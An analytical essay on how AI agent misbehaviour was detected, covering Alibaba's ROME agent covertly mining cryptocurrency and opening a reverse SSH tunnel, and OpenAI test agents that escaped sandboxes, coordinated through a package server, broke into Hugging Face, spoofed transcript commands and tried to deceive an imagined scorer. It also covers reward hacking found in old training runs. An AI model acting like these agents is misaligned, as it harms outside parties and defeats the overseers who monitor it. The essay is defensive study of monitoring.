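In at least one case, an ordinary security tool appears to have caught a model misbehaving during training. The model was ROME, an open-source agent with 30 billion parameters that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba developed to write code and do other computer work. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about training methods and covers the incident in about a page. They published it in December 2025 and revised it in January. Few people noticed the passage until March, when the founder of another AI company posted it on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

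### From the first alert to the agent's logs

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security rule violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team first treated this as a conventional security incident. It suspected that someone had misconfigured the controls on outgoing traffic or that an outsider had broken in. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

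The team then compared the alert times with system measurements and records of the agent's training episodes (individual attempts at a task). The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

According to the team, the agent had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, through which an outside computer can send commands into the network. Blocking incoming connections does not stop such a tunnel, because the connection starts inside the network. The team does not mention the tunnel when describing the alerts, so it may have found the tunnel only in the logs. Neither the mining nor the tunnel was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

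### Why the team suspected an intruder

It was reasonable to suspect an intruder first. Criminals often break into rented servers to mine cryptocurrency, and Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* describes several groups that had done this on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba Cloud lists contact with a mining pool, a service that coordinates many miners, as a trigger for alerts in another of its security products. Mining produces much the same traffic whether an agent or a criminal started it, so the traffic doesn't show which one did.

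Mistaking the agent's actions for a break-in can lead to the wrong repair. After a break-in, a security team would normally change the passwords, close the gap and rebuild the server from a clean copy. But if the agent is responsible, the next training run puts it back on the clean server with valid access. Rebuilding the server might also destroy the logs needed to identify the agent as the cause.

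The recurring violations didn't show that the agent was responsible either. Alibaba Cloud warns that mining software often comes back after an incomplete removal, so a persistent intruder could have produced the same pattern. The evidence pointing to the agent came from the training logs.

### How much the matching times prove

Matching times are strong evidence when one agent is running and weak evidence when many are. Suppose a single agent runs code 10% of the time. The chance that five unrelated alerts would all fall within those periods is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if 100 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them is running code at any given moment is

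1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

The software that managed ROME's training environments can run tens of thousands of them at once. If that many were running, nearly every alert would coincide with some agent's activity, whatever had caused the alert. Investigators therefore have to identify which machine sent the traffic, and preferably which environment on it, before they compare the times of alerts and agent activity.

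The tool calls in the logs are better evidence than the timing. If a command opens a connection to an address and the firewall reports a connection to that address a second later, coincidence is very unlikely. The team did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't check how close the match was. Replaying the episodes in isolation to see whether the traffic reappeared would have been a good test, but the team doesn't mention doing this.

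Matching also requires complete logs. ROME's training pipeline discards episodes with unreliable rewards, such as those with repeated illegal tool calls. A developer who deleted the records of discarded episodes might delete the ones that had set off the firewall. Only the developer has these records, so a company attacked by another developer's agents, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's in July 2026, can't do the matching by itself.

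### Why the firewall caught it

The team stressed that its first warning came from security software, not from the training curves, which track how well a model is learning. One would expect this, because an episode earned a reward only if the agent's work passed all the tests for its task. An agent that also mined cryptocurrency would get the same reward as one that only passed the tests. Mining took computing power away from training, but a slowdown can have many other causes.

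The agent's traffic was easier for the firewall to detect because it resembled a known kind of attack. Security companies have studied criminal cryptocurrency miners for years, and the rules they wrote to detect people also worked on the agent. These rules don't need a baseline of normal behavior, so they would work even if every copy of the agent had been mining since its first day. The team had also removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services, so the training servers probably had little need to contact unfamiliar addresses. That would have made the agent's traffic stand out more.

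The firewall's position also mattered because it provided a second check outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which each agent worked. The sandbox software had its own controls on outgoing traffic, with separate rules for each sandbox, but the team does not explain why these controls failed to prevent the connections. Nothing suggests that the agent could change the firewall's settings. Security software on the server itself would have been less safe. Trend Micro found that several criminal mining programs switched off Alibaba's security features on the servers they had taken over.

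It is less clear that the firewall stopped anything. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that alarms went off and ROME was stopped, but the team wrote only that the firewall flagged the traffic and that the agent had opened the tunnel and used it.

### What the alerts left out

A network firewall records where traffic comes from and where it goes. If 50 sandboxes share a server and its network address, an alert about that address does not identify the sandbox or program responsible. Software on the server can provide more detail. For example, Alibaba Cloud describes alerts from its server security product that include the command line behind a suspicious process or connection. In ROME's case, the team had to get this information from the training logs.

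The alerts also did not show the reason for the traffic. Engineers use SSH every day to manage remote machines. SSH encrypts its traffic, so a firewall can record the address and the amount of data but not the commands.

A network firewall misses harm that never crosses the network. The team later gave the example of an agent that changes protected system files because this is the quickest way to finish a coding task. An agent could do this, or rewrite the tests that grade its work, without sending anything through the firewall. The firewall detected the misuse of hardware only because miners communicate with other computers. If the agent had used the same processors for a pointless calculation that stayed on the server, the company would have lost as much computing power without receiving a firewall alert.

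### No sign that the agent avoided the firewall

The published account contains no evidence that the agent knew about the firewall or changed its behaviour because of it. The tunnel could suggest that it knew, since such a tunnel can get around a block on incoming connections, but the team does not report why the agent opened it. The agent's other traffic was conspicuous enough to set off severe alerts, and the violations continued for several runs after the first alerts, with no reported attempt to disguise them.

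The incident shows that a firewall can catch a model that misbehaves without taking the firewall into account. It provides almost no information about whether a firewall would catch a model that has learned which traffic raises alerts and contacts only destinations the company already allows. The incident also doesn't provide a detection rate, because the team didn't count the alerts or the unauthorised actions that raised no alert.

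### Motives in the press and in the team's account

The team called the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL (reinforcement learning) optimization". The phrase is hard to interpret because an instrumental action is normally a step towards a goal, whereas a side effect can occur without one.

Journalists offered their own explanations for the agent's mining. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor connected the case to convergent instrumental goals, the theory that AI systems with very different aims would all find certain things useful, such as money or computing power. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejected the idea of a conscious choice but described mining as a way to get a high reward.

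The team published none of the agent's reasoning, so these are guesses. The guess about reward also fits poorly with the training method, because the agent earned reward by passing tests, and cryptocurrency would not obviously help it pass them.

There is a duller possibility, which the team does not propose. When an episode succeeds, the final version of ROME's training method reinforces all the steps in it, including useless ones. Each step gets the weight

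G = γ^Δ · R

where R is the final reward, Δ is the number of steps between this one and the end, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ were 0.95, a needless command 20 steps before the end of a successful episode would still get about 36% of the full weight. A habit of running needless commands could grow this way without serving any purpose. This would not explain why the agent first tried mining, though Live Science suggests that its training data may have included something about it.

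Some of the coverage also contradicts the technical report. heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team had ruled out planted instructions and any other manipulation. By its own account, the team ruled out only task prompts that asked for mining or tunnelling, which would not exclude an instruction hidden in a downloaded file. SC Media dates the alerts to 3–7 March 2026, more than two months after the team had described them in print.

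### Doubts about the account

No outsider appears to have confirmed the incident. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, but its summary is AI-generated from press coverage. *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), a column from the Australian newspaper The Age reposted on QOSHE, points out that the technical report had not been peer-reviewed and contained few details about the mining. The researchers and Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions.

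Others doubt that the agent was responsible. In a reply to sfv, in *sfv's Shortform*, one reader suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. A tunnel into Alibaba's network would be much more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent that already works there. A malicious package would also fit the evidence quite well, since the installation would be a tool call, the traffic would start during the same episode, and the logs would show that the agent had triggered it. In that case, the agent would have made a careless mistake, and the team's first suspicion of an outsider would have been partly right. This explanation can't be ruled out without the commands.

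Commenters on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that the model responsible was not ROME. The team describes the incident in a chapter about preparing data, before the chapter on training, and it used other models, including Anthropic's Claude and a larger Alibaba model, to produce examples for ROME to learn from. The team's references to reinforcement learning make ROME more likely, but the passage never names the model.

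The same discussion quotes a post on X, presented as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate unusually high processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner as a suspicious process to investigate. If so, the mining was a misguided part of a security exercise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was unrelated to the task. The quoted passage also doesn't explain the tunnel.

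One commenter said that an AI-text detector had classified the passage about the incident as machine-written, unlike most of the technical report. This is weak evidence that the incident was made up, since researchers also use language models to describe real events. It is a better reason not to read too much into individual words such as "instrumental".

### What the team changed

The team sorted the problems in its logs into three groups, which it called safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It collected, bought and generated examples of each, and built a system that inserts such hazards into ordinary tasks. The hazards are instructions in the prompt, malicious files in a code repository, or tools with harmful side effects. For each task, the team produced a model run that avoids the hazard, to use in later training.

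Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* and Live Science both report that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team's own account of its response covers only the new data, the adversarial tasks and the training. It mentions no change to the firewall or to the sandbox's controls on outgoing traffic, although a stricter list of permitted addresses would have been the most direct fix and would not have depended on what the model had learned.

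The team gives no figures for how often the violations occurred before or after the new training. Its main evaluations measured tool use, general problem-solving and work in a command-line terminal, and an agent could score well on these while still engaging in unauthorised activity.

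## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

ROME set off a firewall alert by doing something that criminals also do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did many such things at once and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and tools noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but the next alert came six days after it ended.

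The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all of them could install software from a shared package server. They found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for each other through this server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

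### What each detector picked up

Most of the following sequence of events comes from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A port sweep checks many machines in a network for open entry points.

| Date | Source of the signal | Reading | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | OpenAI staff | An agent using a message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it |
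| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | A port sweep inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's outage alert | The package server had stopped working | Responders found that agents had taken it over, and rebuilt it; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | No alert reported at OpenAI | None | The tests continued |
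| Probably 13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, with a language model sorting the signals | Many weak signals that together pointed to a break-in | Hugging Face cut off the agents and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls connected with the package server | OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
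| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face staff | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role on 21 July |

None of OpenAI's automated alerts depended on the agents' words. The port sweep is a familiar sign of an intruder, and the alert about identity-related calls resembles behaviour analytics for accounts. The outage alert, which was not a security tool, went off because the agents had used the server so heavily that it broke down.

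The alert of 19 July concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own network. These attacks had played no part in the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI connected them to the break-in the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced that address.

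### Failures to act

Three early signals gave OpenAI enough information to step in before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw the message board in use. In June, responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. In July, they found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover of the server.

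The responses were too narrow. In July, the responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought up a new server. These steps are sensible after a break-in, but here the agents came back with the next run. The first of the new runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

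OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticises the technical report for leaving out OpenAI employees' reasoning. The port sweep may have looked normal because the agents were taking a hacking test. An analyst who expects an agent to attack has to judge whether it is attacking the right target, which is harder than recognising an attack. But the responders had also found the message board, even though the test was supposed to keep the agents apart.

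OpenAI stopped the tests after the alert of 19 July, but not immediately. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they used these credentials. Still, an agent with enough access could switch off or mislead the tool meant to catch it, so whether the detector keeps working can depend on how quickly people respond.

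### Failures to detect

OpenAI reports no alert from 8 to 13 July, when the agents got back on the internet, set up a new message board and spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way through the package server.

Traffic through that server was hard to attribute. The server was allowed to contact the internet, so a network log would show the server's address, not the agent's. Many agents shared one login until the rebuild, and afterwards they could leave messages without logging in. Behaviour analytics would have had trouble telling the agents apart, as with any shared account.

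The amount of activity should have been easier to notice. The part of the server's storage that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were agents' messages or pieces of files. From a sample of the rest, METR estimates that more than 90% were related to cheating and fewer than 5% looked like normal use. A fixed limit on new entries per hour could have raised an alarm, but a baseline learned from past activity might not have, because agents had been misusing the old server since at least May and the new one had no history.

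OpenAI also had monitors suited to detecting this behaviour. It was already using them to check agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on the ExploitGym evaluations.

Later agents benefited from the week in which OpenAI missed the earlier activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model from the same family as Astra found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator credential. If OpenAI had detected the earlier activity, it could have replaced the key.

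### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate likely threats from everyday noise in its security data. According to its first account, the company discovered the compromise by connecting several of these signals. This approach resembles the combined systems in Canale's simulation, which did much better than baselines alone.

Detection was slow, however. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July. The first account, published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

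Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, says that several layers of security software had produced signals, but that nobody had raised their severity as they should have and the signals did not form a single picture during the attack. This is less flattering than the first account, which presented the correlation of signals as the success. The two accounts could both be true if the correlation worked only after the agents had done most of their work.

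Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents' thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Human intruders usually try to avoid failures because failures attract attention. So many failures make it easier for an anomaly detector to flag that something is wrong, but they make the few actions that matter harder to find.

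Some of the evidence in the logs was encoded, so a simple search recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. The agents also sent instructions and results through ordinary public websites, which, as noze points out, would not set off an alarm based on a site's reputation.

Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's records, but it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had used as a base. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs and matched them with its own logs, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). A victim can therefore do part of the matching that identified ROME, if it can get the attacker's records. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it.

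Most of the attack ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process stopped them but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day and a half later. If the organisers had continued, its responders would have faced a larger and better-coordinated attack.

### Classifiers that would have flagged the assigned task

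OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the misuse classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI claims in its technical report that these classifiers would have flagged high-risk replies in ExploitGym as unsafe, which is probably true. METR also thinks they would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not test this.

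But the agents' assigned task was to attack software, so a classifier that recognises attacks would flag agents that were following instructions along with those that were breaking into another company. If 20,000 agents took the test, which fits METR's "tens of thousands", and the classifier flagged them all, its precision with 700 intruders among them would be 3.5%, no better than picking agents at random.

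OpenAI could have let the classifiers record alerts without blocking anything, which would have left its measurements intact. The alerts would still have been of little use, because the evaluation itself would have triggered them. Blocking might well have prevented the intrusion, but only by stopping the evaluation as well.

OpenAI's Auto-review is better suited to the problem because it assesses risky actions before they happen, rather than only checking whether a text is about hacking. When OpenAI ran it on some of the transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it used or the false positive rate. The false positive rate matters a great deal because Auto-review would have to allow thousands of legitimate attacks on the assigned targets.

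OpenAI also reports that its production software and instructions can make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. These safeguards prevent misbehaviour rather than detect it, and a low rate per agent is less reassuring when agents share what they find. If each of 20,000 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out and telling the others, an average of 20 would do so. If that chance were 100 times lower, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one agent did.

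### The claim that a reasoning monitor would have caught it

OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert 30 minutes after the escape, which Business Today reported, came from a later version.

The claim is easy to believe, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One observed that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope". There were also many agents to catch. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each one, and these chances were independent, the chance of catching at least one would be

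1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%

The chances would not be fully independent, because copies of a model reason in similar ways. Still, even a fairly poor monitor would probably have caught at least one agent. A successful replay therefore doesn't show that the monitor has high recall for an agent working alone.

False alarms would also have been less of a problem than usual. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents used the message board, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have flagged 1,080 of those agents and 188 others, for a precision of about 85%. But OpenAI now requires such monitoring in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of those runs presumably contain nothing like this. OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the monitor, so the number of false alarms responders would face in an ordinary week is unknown.

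OpenAI may also have tuned the monitor on the incident itself. It used what it had learned from its investigation to improve a monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so that it could search old runs for them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor behind the claim includes these improvements. If it does, the replay tested the monitor on examples its developers had already studied. METR and Redwood Research did not check the claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation.

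### The scorer that the agents imagined

A replay also assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way with the monitor running. The incident provides some evidence against this assumption, because the agents believed something was reading their transcripts.

Some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They concluded that a scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its answer by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate answers that would have earned full marks, but did not use them because they expected to be caught. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer they expected.

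According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI and Hugging Face emphasise the theft of answers instead. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that the agents could already produce answers, although both motives may have played a part.

The agents tried to tamper with the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which they apparently thought it wouldn't. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned that they didn't need to disguise their reasoning because OpenAI generally doesn't train on it.

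If a reasoning monitor had begun stopping runs, the agents would have had a motive to disguise their reasoning as well. An agent that found wording the monitor missed could have shared it with hundreds of others on the message board. The agents might have failed to disguise their reasoning, since GPT-5.6 Sol had limited control over its chain of thought in OpenAI's tests. Astra has much more control, so a replay with the July agents is weak evidence of what the monitor would catch now. The monitor also had not shaped these models through training. It could shape later models if OpenAI does not keep its monitors separate from the reward models it plans to add to discourage misaligned behaviour.

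OpenAI's new rules for responders may help more than the monitor. For the most severe alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the staff needed a reason to stop the run, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue if the system rated the alert severe enough.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them. A decoy credential that no legitimate task requires could raise very few false alarms, and it would not require a baseline or a judgement about intent. The July agents searched for exposed credentials, so they might well have tried one. A more careful agent could learn to avoid credentials that seem suspiciously easy to find.

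### Transcripts that did not match the commands

The attempts to fool the scorer also damaged the records that a monitor would use. Agents developed a way to take over part of the system that carries out tool calls. The transcript then showed one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST".

METR's investigators found clear signs of such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, and knew that their search had missed some. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. An agent had to set up the substitution with actions that appeared in its transcript, so a monitor could have caught the preparation. The investigators could not rule out more skilful tampering.

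OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to contradict METR, which found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that the system correctly recorded whatever the tool returned, but a monitor reading that record would still be judging a command that had never run.

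An operator could check for this by comparing the transcript with logs from another machine. If the transcript shows an agent printing a word while the package server records a request from that agent, one of the two records is wrong. But the agents had administrator access to the package server for part of July, so the second log has to come from a machine they can't control.

### Doubts about analysis written by AI

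Greenblatt and his METR colleagues, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, and the agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

The three investigators warn readers not to trust this analysis too much. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

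They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first analysis had, if anything, overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

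This is a worrying mistake for a monitor because the approval came from agents with no authority to give it, and the reviewer should have known that. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* similarly tended to accept plausible technical excuses. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that the model was deliberately misleading them, though they found no specific case of it lying.

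Some of the difficulty came from the size of the task, since an agent reconstructing a week of activity by more than 1,000 other agents has a harder job than a monitor answering a fixed question about one run. But OpenAI's conclusions about how this behaviour developed in training also rest on monitors' interpretations of reasoning, in reviews covering millions of runs. Those conclusions would be more reliable if people who had not seen the monitors' verdicts checked a sample.

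### Responders whom the classifiers blocked

OpenAI's agents worked without misuse classifiers, but the leading commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use to analyse the attack had them. The providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

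The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own machines. It helped them complete in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Running it locally also meant they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves, but it did not conclude that providers should remove their safeguards.

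METR's investigators had the same problem at OpenAI, where cyber classifiers initially interfered with their work. OpenAI solved it by giving them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, and the investigators describe this access as crucial.

The classifiers correctly identified the attack commands as real and dangerous. But the requests were legitimate because of who was making them and why, and the commands contained no information about that. On ExploitGym, the missing information was the agent's permissions rather than the user's role. Interpreting the commands more accurately would not solve either problem.

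A sentence such as "I am responding to a security incident" would not be enough, because an attacker can write the same thing. The provider has to confirm the user's role some other way, for example by approving an organisation's account. Approval takes time, which is a good reason to arrange it before an incident. An agent's permissions should likewise come from its operator, because another agent can write an approval it has no authority to give. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. A monitor that accepted any approval in the transcript could have made the same mistake.

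### Misbehaviour that OpenAI found in old training runs

OpenAI discovered other misbehaviour only when it reviewed its training records. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website that had no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly.

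A developer who looked only at the scores would have counted both runs as successes. The records showed the reasoning and actions, but OpenAI had either not monitored these runs or not recognised the behaviour. It has since found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

The same review shows how a simple count of alerts can mislead. Over that training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, increased sharply. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, so other developers have reason to track the serious cases separately.
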